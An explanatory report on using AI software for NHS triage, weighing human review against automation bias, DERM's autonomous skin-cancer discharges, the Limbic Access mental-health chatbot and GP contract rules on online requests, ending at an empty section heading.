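A human check can make the results worse. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses and two LLMs with doctors' triage of about 1,500 children. The nurses agreed with the doctors in 53% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76% and Grok 3 in 47%. Replacing all of ChatGPT's ratings with the nurses' would therefore have lowered agreement with the doctors, while replacing Grok's would have raised it. A reviewer needs to be better than the product being checked at the specific task, and a buyer shouldn't assume this. But overall agreement doesn't show whether the nurses or the LLMs missed more seriously ill children, which matters more.

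Doctors don't always make good use of an accurate model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement.

### The case for keeping one

Patients often leave out the most important fact when they first make contact. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, give the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, which suggests bleeding around the brain. The tool doesn't ask how the headache began, and assigns her to routine follow-up.

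A clinician who has little information about a patient's headache should be more cautious, because missing a bleed is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test on 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which LLMs became barely more cautious as information was removed. When the patient's history was cut from complete to 20% complete, the share of cases that a model flagged as needing more information before a decision rose from 5.2% to 13.8%.

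A reviewer doesn't automatically solve this problem. A GP reading the tool's summary would see "headache since yesterday" and nothing about the suitcase, because the patient never mentioned it. In UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients*, Dennis Reed of the patient group Silver Voices worries that people who are confused or in pain may misreport their symptoms. A tidy summary could hide those errors too. A GP who notices that a question is missing and has time to phone the patient and ask it provides much more protection than one who only clicks "approve" on the summary.

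Accountability is another reason to have a clinician check decisions. The Royal College of Nursing (RCN), a union and professional body, has asked for qualified professionals to keep the final decision. Its general statement on AI, *AI has great potential and must enhance personal nursing care* (2025), calls for "clear lines of accountability". A clinician can explain a decision to a patient and answer to a regulator for it. But a clinician with seven seconds to approve each disposition would be responsible for decisions they had no real chance to consider. It would be more honest to name a senior clinician who answers for the rules the software follows, and give that person the power to switch the software off.

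Public support for AI in health care is also conditional, according to the National Commission's research, which the UK government published in 2026. People were more cautious about AI that influences diagnosis, treatment or access to care than about administrative uses, and they expected "meaningful human oversight". In a Health Foundation survey of 8,000 patients and 2,000 NHS staff, cited by Pulse, 49% said they would use the app's advice function.

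These findings don't show that patients want a clinician to read every form. Some may prefer an immediate answer and a quick way to reach a person if the answer seems wrong. A surgery could ask its patients which they would choose, and for which problems.

### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, weakens the case for human review because a reviewer who tends to accept the software's answer will miss some of its errors. Even a diligent reviewer can develop this bias. After forty correct suggestions, they have good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and checking it properly means repeating the work that the software was meant to save.

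Experience reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly.

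Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations. The doctors given flawed advice scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Since half of their advice was correct, their scores presumably fell further on the cases with errors.

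*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that AI explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. People also defer more when advice is harder to check, which is a concern for online triage, where the reviewer can't see the patient.

A targeted warning looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other LLMs. This group scored significantly higher than the doctors who saw only the advice. The same approach might work for triage, but the traffic light could stay green if all the models made the same mistake.

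### Harmful advice in 16 Kenyan clinics

These experiments used invented cases or simulated AI. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied real consultations at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private social enterprise. Most patients there see clinical officers, who are not doctors but can diagnose and prescribe. The officer wrote notes on the patient and could press a button to send the notes, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o. The model returned possible diagnoses, tests and treatments, and the officer decided whether to change anything.

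A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024, comparing the notes before and after the advice. They judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 cases (7.8%), with major safety concerns in 37 of them. The officers adopted this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, or 58% in total. (The often-quoted 59% comes from adding rounded percentages.) They did not act on it in the other 48 cases (42%). Follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

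The 58% is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the cases with major concerns, many turned out to be matters of judgement. Most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. In those cases the officer hadn't deferred to the software, because both had made the same mistake.

Triage carries a particular risk that a classifier and the receptionists who check it will make the same mistakes, because the classifier may have learned from those receptionists' past decisions.

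The officers also acted on only about 22% of the recommendations that could have reduced a risk in their original notes, and they left their notes unchanged in 62% of consultations. Effort may explain part of the difference between how they responded to good and bad advice, since following good advice usually meant changing a plan, while following bad advice sometimes meant keeping it.

A later randomised trial in the same clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found similar reluctance. This version of the software checked the notes automatically and showed a red alert when it detected a critical problem. Independent doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers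 considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified. Treatment failed in about 2% of patients whether or not their officer had the software. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

None of these studies tested having a clinician check triage decisions made from online forms. The closest evidence is from Healthdirect, where nurses overruled the software in about one encounter in six, usually to raise the urgency. This shows that reviewers intervene, but not how often they were right or how many errors they missed.

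A surgery can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing invented requests with known errors into their list. It could also ask reviewers to record their own urgency rating before they see the software's. This should reduce automation bias, though each review would take longer.

### When a review is worth its cost

A clinician should review a request when

p × s × L > c.

Here p is the chance that the software has under-triaged the request, s is the share of such errors that the reviewer catches, L is the average harm from a miss, and c is the cost of the review. L and c must be in the same unit, such as pounds.

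Suppose several practices together receive 10,000 requests a month. Each review takes two minutes of a clinician's time at £150 an hour, so the cost of a review, c, is £5. The software under-triages 2% of requests, and the average miss does £500 worth of harm, averaged over many misses that do no harm and a few that end in an emergency operation or a death. These figures are invented for illustration.

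If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, each review prevents harm valued at 0.02 × 0.80 × £500 = £8 on average, which is more than the £5 it costs. Over the month, reviewers catch 160 of the 200 errors and prevent £80,000 of harm for £50,000 of clinicians' time.

If reviewers catch only 42% of the misses, as in the Kenyan clinics, they catch 84 and prevent £42,000 of harm for the same £50,000. Each review then costs £5 and prevents £4.20 of harm, so review is no longer worthwhile, even though the software and the patients are the same. With these figures, review stops being worthwhile once the catch rate falls below 50%.

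A surgery that decides not to review the AI's decisions puts an upper limit on the price of harm, even if some people object to pricing harm at all. Working out that limit may change the surgery's decision. For example, if the AI under-triages 2% of patients and a review catches 80% of those misses, refusing to spend £5 on a review implies that the average miss does less than £312.50 of harm.

p and L also have to refer to the same kind of error. The 17.2% under-triage rate in the review by Alamoudi and colleagues, for example, includes many patients whom the software placed just one level too low. A surgery that used that rate for p would need a much smaller L than a surgery that counted only dangerous misses.

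The calculation is more useful when done separately for different kinds of request, so the next table divides the same 10,000 requests and 200 misses into three groups.

| Requests | Number | Misses | Average harm per miss | Value of a review at 80% caught | Value at 42% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants, pregnancy and repeat contacts | 1,000 | 40 | £1,000 | £32.00 | £16.80 |
| Other self-care and refusal outcomes | 2,000 | 60 | £600 | £14.40 | £7.56 |
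| Everything else | 7,000 | 100 | £240 | £2.74 | £1.44 |
| All requests | 10,000 | 200 | £500 | £8.00 | £4.20 |

At £5 each, reviews are worth the cost in the top two groups even if reviewers catch only 42% of errors, but not in the third group even if they catch 80%. Reviewing only the top two groups would take 100 hours a month, compared with 333 for reviewing everything. At the 42% catch rate, it would produce a net benefit of about £17,000, while reviewing everything would lose £8,000.

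The surgery could use some of the saved time to review requests more carefully. If spending five minutes on each review instead of two, perhaps with a call to the patient, raised the catch rate in those groups from 42% to 80%, the net benefit would rise to about £23,000. Checking 3,000 requests thoroughly would then be better than looking quickly at all 10,000.

The formula leaves out some effects of review. A reviewer can save appointments by correcting over-triage, but may also wrongly downgrade a patient whom the software had correctly sent to hospital, as the officers' reluctance to follow good advice in Kenya suggests. Any harm from the delay, which is greatest overnight, should count against review, as should time spent correcting bad output. Lynn Woolsey, the RCN's chief nursing officer, said that new systems must not create bureaucracy in this way, according to The Next Web.

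### Why the best model depends on the cost of errors

Choosing the software involves the same trade-off. In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) tested three LLMs on 200 invented patients with fever, based on patterns in 1,200 real visits to Nigerian primary health centres. For each patient, the model had to choose between treatment at the health centre, referral that day and immediate referral. Half the cases were emergencies that needed immediate referral.

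The published results work out as follows. The last row is a simple program that refers everyone immediately.

| Model | Emergencies referred immediately | Patients over-triaged | Patients under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 | 70 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 of 100 | 43 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 of 100 | 2 | 106 |
| Refer everyone | 100 of 100 | 100 | 0 |

If all errors of the same kind count equally, the choice depends on how many over-triaged patients are as bad as one under-triaged patient. If it is more than 7.5, the program that refers everyone has the lowest weighted error total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is best between about 1.6 and 7.5, and Llama 3.3 70B is best between about 0.5 and 1.6. Below about 0.5, Llama 3.1 8B is best, even though it gave 77 of the 100 emergencies a less urgent referral.

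Gabriel and Olawuyi used a more detailed set of penalties, with heavier ones for more dangerous errors, and found that a different program did best in each of three scenarios. The refer-everyone program did best where missed emergencies were catastrophic and referrals carried a small penalty. Llama 3.1 8B did best where hospitals were nearly full. They report that Llama 3.3 70B narrowly beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a balanced scenario, but this result looks wrong. With the penalties printed for that scenario, the published error counts give Claude an average penalty of at most 0.90 per patient and Llama 3.3 70B at least 0.91, which would put Claude ahead. The general finding that the best program depends on the scenario still holds, because the simpler calculation also produces different winners.

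These rankings don't carry over to an English surgery, where far fewer than half of requests are emergencies and referring everyone would overwhelm the hospital. But the surgery faces the same choice, and before it compares products it should decide how many unnecessary urgent appointments it would accept to avoid one miss. Otherwise the supplier's default settings will determine that number.

### Rules for partial autonomy

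Most surgeries will not be able to estimate p, s and L for every request, but they can use simpler rules to direct clinicians to the requests where a check is likely to do the most good.

**Software may only raise urgency.** If the surgery's protocol gives a same-day appointment to anyone with abdominal pain, the software may change this to "emergency department now" but not to "next week". The software then can't directly assign a patient less urgency than the protocol would, but it also can't free up same-day appointments, which is one of the main reasons to buy it. If it wrongly raised 5% of the 10,000 requests, clinicians would have 500 more urgent cases a month. Staff might also be reassured when a form has no warning and read it less carefully. The surgery could similarly let receptionists raise the urgency the software assigns but let only clinicians lower it.

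**A clinician should review every self-care and refusal outcome**, because the patient may not see anyone afterwards. A patient with a routine appointment will at least meet a clinician eventually, though for appendicitis that may be too late. NHS 111, by contrast, applies much of its required checking to less urgent ambulance outcomes. The review has to happen before the patient gets the answer, or soon enough afterwards for a phone call to help.

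**A clinician reviews cases in which the AI's confidence falls below a set threshold.** Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous telemedicine service that used such a threshold. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters above the threshold and 87.0% of those below it. The threshold screened out 82.1% of the diagnoses that later proved unrelated to the right one, so nearly a fifth of these serious errors would have passed without review. The study's patients also had a single, fairly clear problem, which makes the task easier than first-contact triage. Since some models are as confident in their dangerous errors as in their correct answers, this rule should supplement the others.

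**Infants, pregnant patients and repeat contacts go straight to a clinician.** Infants can't describe their symptoms and can deteriorate quickly. Pregnancy changes the likely causes of abdominal pain, and software may not account for it. In one of the Kenyan consultations, the LLM failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with lower-right abdominal pain. A second contact about the same problem may mean that the first decision was wrong. The software can apply most of this rule from dates of birth and previous requests, without relying on a model. But it must ask whether the patient could be pregnant, because her record may not mention it and she may not know.

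**A clinician samples the rest.** Sampling does little for patients outside the sample. If clinicians checked 200 of the 7,000 remaining requests in the worked example, they would expect to find about three of the 100 misses. The sample still helps the audit after launch, because a sudden rise in misses found would suggest that p had changed.

Fixed rules can also direct reviewers to patients who look seriously ill. Gabriel and Olawuyi suggest that a model that regularly downgrades emergencies might still be safe to use if a doctor reviewed its same-day referrals for these patients. A separate method, such as a rule based on temperature or breathing rate, would have to identify them. A surgery's online form rarely includes those measurements, so the method used there would have to rely on symptoms.

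For software that has passed the tests described earlier, a cautious surgery could combine the rules like this.

| The software's decision | The human check |
|---|---|
| "Emergency department now" or "call 999" | The patient gets the advice at once, and staff follow up |
| Same-day appointment for an adult | The software books alone, and the clinician reads the request that day |
| Routine appointment for an adult | The software books alone if its confidence is high; clinicians sample these bookings and review the others first |
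| Self-care, pharmacy or refusal | A clinician reviews it before the patient gets the answer |
| Any non-emergency decision about an infant, a pregnant patient or a repeat contact | A clinician triages the request |

Routine appointments carry the most risk, because they are numerous and a missed case may go unnoticed for days. A surgery could start by reviewing all of them and stop only when its own records justify it, much as staged authorisation would require. Data protection limits on solely automated decisions would still apply wherever the software acts alone.

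Under this arrangement, an adult who reports at 3am that they have had abdominal pain for two days could get a same-day appointment, or advice to go to hospital, without waiting for anyone to check the decision. A clinician would have to agree before the software could tell the patient that the pain was constipation and suggest a laxative. Overnight, when no clinician is available, the software should instead offer the first urgent appointment of the morning and list the warning signs that mean the patient shouldn't wait for it.

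## Letting software refer or discharge in specialist services

Under cautious rules for a GP surgery, a clinician would have to agree before software told a patient that nobody needed to see them. Some NHS hospitals have dropped that check for suspected skin cancer. In mental health, a chatbot takes self-referrals and flags suicide risk before any clinician is involved. Researchers have also tried software on the referral letters that GPs send to hospitals. Each of these tasks is narrower than handling all the requests that arrive through a surgery's online form.

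### How DERM discharges a patient

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, analyses photographs of moles and other skin lesions after a GP has seen the patient and referred them urgently for suspected cancer. A photographer or healthcare assistant records the patient's history and photographs the lesion using a smartphone with a dermoscope, a magnifying lens for skin.

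DERM labels each lesion as one of three cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma or basal cell carcinoma), one of three other types that may still need attention, or benign. A patient with only benign lesions leaves the urgent pathway with the result and safety-netting advice. A dermatologist reviews all other cases. DERM over-triages on purpose. As Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) explain in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, it assigns the most dangerous label that crosses a set threshold, even if a harmless one is more likely.

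Staff first exclude cases DERM isn't meant for, including children, patients with more than three suspicious lesions, and lesions that are ulcerated, too big for the lens, hidden by hair, under a nail, or on the palms or soles. At services using DERM, about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.

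DERM was a class I device until June 2022, when a British approved body certified it as class IIa. In early 2025 it gained a European certificate for class III, the highest class. Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system* presents this as authorisation to make clinical decisions without oversight. By March 2025, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital leads the way with autonomous AI technology* (2025) described benign results that needed no review by the dermatology team.

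Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that NHS England's South East region began introducing DERM at all 18 of its hospital trusts in October 2026. Twenty-five trusts in England already used it. The company says DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients, but that total includes patients whose results a dermatologist checked, so it doesn't show how many the software has discharged alone.

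HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) gives figures from two hospital sites that let DERM discharge patients autonomously. Of 8,391 patients on the autonomous pathway, DERM discharged 31% at one site and 25% at the other, or between 2,100 and 2,600 people in total. Dermatologists discharged about another quarter after reviewing images.

At those sites, 86% of patients consented to an autonomous decision. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends informed consent before DERM analyses a patient's images. Patients can decline and have a dermatologist assess the lesion instead, so their consent is more convincing than a ticked box on a surgery's only online form.

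### How many cancers it misses

NICE approved DERM in May 2025 for three years, on condition that the company collects more evidence. NICE's committee had at first recommended further research instead. While the company collects this evidence, a health professional must review every case involving a patient with black or brown skin, because nearly all the data come from white patients.

The main safety figure is sensitivity, the share of real cancers that the software detects. NICE relied partly on two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists, DERM-003 and DERM-005. A newer paper, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), covers a dermatology department in north-west England. Another, *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, is by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who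 all work for the manufacturer.

| Source | Condition | DERM's sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Dermatologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | Skin cancer | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 93.8% (90.0–96.3), face to face |
| DERM-005 | Skin cancer | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 97.0% (88.7–99.5), from images |
| Earnshaw and colleagues | Skin cancer, biopsied lesions | 95.3% (90.5–98.1) | 88.5% (82.3–93.2), face to face |
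| McLauchlan and colleagues | Melanoma | 98.1% (97.5–98.6) | Not compared |
| McLauchlan and colleagues | Squamous cell carcinoma | 96.9% (96.1–97.6) | Not compared |

NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, but neither of the two comparative studies tested for equivalence. The DERM-005 interval allows for 15 missed cancers in every 100. The third row overstates DERM's performance, because most of those lesions had reached a dermatologist only after DERM flagged them. It also understates the dermatologists' performance, because they were suspicious enough to order a biopsy even when cancer wasn't their first diagnosis.

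The manufacturer's figures are the most precise, covering 1,889 melanomas, of which DERM missed about 36. But 22.5% of the lesions DERM assessed had no confirmed outcome. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) had already criticised the company's earlier data in a commentary, and in *Response* the DERM team conceded that their point about patients lost from the analysis was partly correct. Sensitivity for melanoma was lower in a study of lesions that doctors had already chosen to biopsy. According to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026), a product called DERM+ missed eight of 126 melanomas, a sensitivity of 93.7%, but found all 102 squamous cell carcinomas.

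DERM's accuracy may never be compared directly with that of dermatologists reading images. In March 2026, NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* moved this comparison from "essential" to supporting evidence. The company must still show how DERM affects workload and how accurate it is on black and brown skin.

### What a second reader adds

Hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk used DERM in 2021 and 2022, and a consultant working with the company checked every planned discharge within 48 hours. With the first version of the software, these second readers overturned 583 of 1,561 discharges, and the hospitals found 12 skin cancers among those patients. With the next version, the second readers overturned 734 of 1,783 discharges, and the hospitals found no skin cancers among those patients. Thomas and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company,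 concluded that the second reader could be removed.

The study in north-west England, by contrast, led Earnshaw and colleagues to think it might be premature to remove human review. Over three months from November 2024, dermatologists remotely reviewed 311 of DERM's assessments and sent 80 patients to a clinic. Four of those patients had cancers that DERM had called benign, one squamous cell and three basal cell.

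According to NICE's published prices, the company charges £17 for a second reading, so 311 readings would cost about £5,300, or £1,300 for each cancer found. The clinic visits for the 76 patients who turned out not to have cancer would add to that. By the rule that a review should prevent more harm than it costs, this is a low price for finding a melanoma. It is less clearly worthwhile for a basal cell carcinoma, which usually grows slowly and rarely spreads. For the later version in Birmingham and West Suffolk, 1,783 readings at the same price would have cost about £30,000 without finding any cancers.

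These results come from different hospitals, years and versions of the software, so a new hospital can't assume that either applies. NHS England suggests that each site start with a second reader and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence", but doesn't say how many cases that should take. If second readers check 300 discharges and find no cancer, the true rate of cancer among discharged patients could still be about 1 in 100, even assuming that the readers would have recognised every cancer.

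### Looking for cancers after discharge

Without a second reader, a service loses its quickest way to discover mistakes and has to see whether discharged patients come back. In the Birmingham and West Suffolk study, a cancer counted as missed if the patient returned with the same lesion within six months of discharge. Three dermatologists and an AI expert examined the images, history and biopsy report for each error. They considered whether the lesion should have been excluded, the lesion looked unusual or the software had failed. If the patient had returned, they also judged whether the cancer was probably there the first time.

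By the time Thomas and colleagues published, none of the patients the service had discharged after assessment by those versions of DERM had returned with a cancer. But a patient with a slow-growing cancer might return after a year, or go to a different hospital. The same weakness affects the newer results from the two autonomous sites, where missed cancers were "rare" and no harm came to light "within available follow-up". HealthDay gives neither the number of missed cancers nor the length of follow-up.

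NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) names a better source, the national cancer registration service, which could show a later diagnosis wherever it was made. Checking every discharged patient against that register after one, two and three years would give a far more reliable miss rate. The South East rollout will last three years, which is long enough to start these checks.

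### Who acts on a risk answer in Limbic Access

Limbic Access is a chatbot on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies services, which treat adults with anxiety and depression and let them refer themselves. It collects contact details, checks eligibility and asks about symptoms. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* lists the questionnaires the chatbot uses, including the PHQ-9 for depression, which includes a question about thoughts of self-harm. The chatbot uses machine learning to infer the most likely diagnoses and adds a report to the patient's record for the clinician who will assess them.

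Most of the chatbot's output therefore goes to a person before anyone decides on treatment. The exception is acute risk, where the software acts alone, but only to raise the urgency. If a patient's answers indicate suicidal intent, the chatbot immediately directs them to emergency services and sends the service a "crisis alert", according to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*.

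The chatbot can't make the phone call, though, so after the message appears, the patient has to contact the emergency services, or someone at the clinic has to notice the alert and reach the patient. A service that buys the chatbot should name the person who receives alerts, including at night and on weekends, and set a time limit for responding. If the clinic is closed and nobody reads alerts until Monday, the patient has only the message on the screen. Someone who conceals suicidal thoughts triggers no alert, so the clinician has to ask about them again at the assessment.

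The research has mostly been about access and efficiency. In a comparison of 129,400 patients by Habicht and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), referrals rose by 15% at services that adopted the chatbot and by 6% at similar services that didn't. In an earlier study, summarised in *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care*, patients who used the chatbot waited less time for assessment and treatment, dropped out less and recovered more often. Some of the researchers had developed and sold the product. The study was also observational, so patients who chose to complete a long online questionnaire may have been more motivated from the start.

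The newer work links the tool to clinicians' resilience and preparedness. That finding matters to the services, but neither it nor the earlier results on waiting and recovery can show how often the chatbot failed to flag someone in danger. Measuring that would require comparing the chatbot's risk level with the clinician's at assessment, and following up the people who never attended. The result would still be uncertain, because a patient's risk can change in the days between the chatbot's assessment and the clinician's.

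### Sorting referral letters

When a GP refers a patient to hospital, a specialist normally reads the letter and either chooses a clinic and an urgency or returns it with advice. In 2020, Spasić and Button tested whether software could help with letters about muscle and joint problems. Their program grouped the letters by topic and used the topics to predict patients' treatment much better than chance. This was a feasibility study, and it doesn't show that such a program could safely reject a referral.

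Evaluations of letter-sorting software usually count how often it agrees with consultants, but that figure can hide the errors that matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that consultants would return 150 of 1,000 letters. The software would score 95% if it returned only 100 of those and gave the other 50 patients appointments that the consultants thought unnecessary. It would also score 95% if it returned all 150 plus 50 that the consultants would have accepted, in which case it would reject 200 patients, a quarter of them wrongly.

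The second program is more dangerous, because the hospital may never learn that a rejected letter described a cancer. It would be safer, as with refusals at a surgery, to have a consultant read every letter the software would reject and let the software book the rest. The hospital would still need to check for urgent patients booked as routine.

### Why a good result on a lesion doesn't cover abdominal pain

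The next table sets the three tasks beside general first contact.

| | DERM | Limbic Access | Referral letters | A surgery's online form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Could this lesion be cancer? | What are the symptoms, and is there an immediate risk? | Which clinic, and how soon? | What might be wrong, how urgent is it and who should deal with it? |
| Whether the true answer becomes known | By biopsy if doctors suspect cancer; otherwise only if the patient returns or someone checks the cancer register | Partly, at the assessment | At the appointment, but rarely after a rejection | Only if someone traces what happened |
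| How common the danger is | About 6% of urgent skin referrals are cancer | Varies with the service and with what counts as risk | Varies by specialty | Emergencies are rare, and of many kinds |
| Who sees the patient next | A dermatologist, or nobody if the result is benign | A clinician at the service | A specialist, or the GP after a rejection | A clinician, a pharmacist or nobody |

The third row affects how to read the company's claim, reported by Stanciuc, that DERM rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time. This figure is the share of benign results that are correct. Since only about 6% of urgent skin referrals are cancer, a program that called every lesion benign would be right about 94% of the time. The share also changes with the mix of patients, even if the software performs as before.

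The calculation below uses the results of DERM-005, in which DERM detected 94.0% of cancers and correctly cleared 73.3% of lesions that weren't cancer. The second column shows what would happen if people used DERM without seeing a GP first and 0.5% of their lesions were cancer, a figure invented for illustration.

| Per 10,000 lesions | 6% are cancer | 0.5% are cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 564 | 47 |
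| Cancers missed | 36 | 3 |
| Other lesions flagged | 2,510 | 2,657 |
| Benign results that are correct | 99.5% | 99.96% |
| Lesions flagged for each cancer found | About 5 | About 58 |

Without the GP, the headline figure improves but the software becomes much less useful, because dermatologists would have to review more than ten times as many lesions to find each cancer.

In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, which works from an ordinary smartphone photograph and is meant for places such as GP surgeries and pharmacies. NICE's assessment did not cover use before referral. A Dutch trial of a different skin app suggests what such use might lead to. According to The Hospitalist, among nearly 20,000 people in one insurance plan, those with free access to the app were no more likely to have a skin cancer diagnosed within a year, but made more visits about benign lesions.

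Software that triages patients from a surgery's form faces the same difficulty and several more. DERM looks for a small group of diseases in a standard picture taken by trained staff. The patient with two days of abdominal pain types a few sentences and may not mention the fainting. Dozens of conditions could explain the pain, and software that recognises appendicitis well may be poor at recognising an ectopic pregnancy. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss, so showing it separately for 20 dangerous causes would take about 6,000. For melanoma alone, DERM's maker has nearly 1,900 cases in its data.

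The time available to correct a mistake also differs. Someone whom DERM wrongly discharges can watch the mole and return if it changes, although a delay of months can be serious for a melanoma. Someone with a burst appendix needs treatment within hours. Staff can also send an awkward lesion straight to a dermatologist, but a GP surgery's form has to work for people who don't yet know what kind of problem they have.

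A surgery can still copy much of what hospitals did when they introduced DERM. It can write down exclusions, have a clinician check every discharge at first, and offer the option of a human decision. It could apply these safeguards to a closed question, such as whether a woman with typical symptoms of a urinary infection can go to a pharmacist. But someone must first check that the question fits the patient. If she also has a fever and pain in her side, the infection may have reached her kidneys, and a pharmacy is the wrong place for her. For DERM's patients, a GP has already made that check before the software analyses a picture.

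## Refusals, other ways in and patients served worse

Patients discharged by DERM get a result and safety-netting advice, and they could have asked for a dermatologist instead. When a surgery's software turns someone away, that person may get no result, advice or alternative to the software, and the surgery may not know it happened.

A refusal occurs when someone's attempt to get care from a service ends without the service agreeing to provide it. This includes cases where the person never receives an answer because the form closed or they gave up on it. Many refusals are right, such as sending someone with hay fever to a pharmacy.

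| What happens | What the surgery is likely to have on record | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The software says no | The request and the answer | Count the answers |
| The software suggests a pharmacy or self-care | A closed or cancelled request | Count them, and check who came back or went to hospital |
| The form is closed, or times out | Nothing, unless the supplier logs it | Ask the supplier for blocked visits and timeouts, by hour |
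| The patient gives up partway | Nothing, or a phone call marked "answered" | Count starts as well as submissions, and note the last question reached |

NHS England's monthly statistics count submissions, so they leave out anyone who starts a form but doesn't submit it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people open a surgery's form in a month. Of these, 850 submit it, 30 leave after a warning to call 999, and 120 just stop. Some of the 120 will have felt better or decided to phone. If 90 of the 120 had logged in, staff could check whether each one contacted the surgery or went to an emergency department within a week, and phone a few of those who did neither. To find the questions that make people give up, the surgery would need to keep only the last question each person reached and whether they had reported a red flag, not everything they typed but chose not to send.

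### What the GP contract allows

NHS England's *Standard General Medical Services Contract* (2026), the July version of the terms on which surgeries work for the NHS, requires surgeries to let patients walk in, phone or use the online form throughout core hours, 8am to 6.30pm on working days. Whichever they choose, the surgery must give an "appropriate response": an appointment, advice or care by another method, direction to a suitable service that is available to the patient, or a message to ask for more information or explain when and how the patient will hear more. The surgery must not ask the patient to make contact on another day.

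A practice therefore breaks the contract if its receptionist or chatbot tells a patient "No appointments left, try tomorrow", or if its online form shuts at 11am because the day's requests have reached a limit. NHS England's *Standard General Medical Services Contract Variation Notice* (2026) rules out any cap on online requests during core hours. The practice may send a patient to a pharmacy, but one that has closed for the night is hardly "available". The response must take account of the patient's needs, including the need to avoid putting their health at risk, and, where appropriate, their preferences.

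The contract gives less protection to patients who give up partway through the questions. It requires a surgery to respond to a patient who "contacts" it, and a surgery could argue that someone who didn't finish the questions hadn't contacted it.

The deadlines also depend on the triage decision. The surgery must respond the same day to requests it has identified as clinically urgent, and by the end of the next working day to the rest. If software labels early appendicitis as routine, the surgery therefore gets an extra day to respond. NHS England says urgency is a judgement by "a GP or the practice team" on the information available at first assessment, which leaves it unclear whether software can make that judgement alone. Urgent requests sent outside core hours are due a response during the next core hours. Under these rules, a patient who reports abdominal pain on a Saturday night might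 hear nothing until Monday evening, so a form that stays open at weekends needs to give emergency advice immediately.

Patients can't themselves enforce a surgery's contract with the NHS body that commissions it, because the contract gives rights only to those two parties. Patients can complain, and the NHS body can act.

Healthwatch, the national patient watchdog, explains in *How will the new GP contract improve the experience* (2026) that forms closing partway through the day pushed people onto busy phone lines. The ban on caps keeps the forms open, but it doesn't create appointments. The BMA (2025) objected that the government had not put safeguards in place against patients sending urgent requests online. A surgery that can no longer close its form also has a stronger reason to let software redirect people, so it becomes more important to count redirections.

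### What regulators expect

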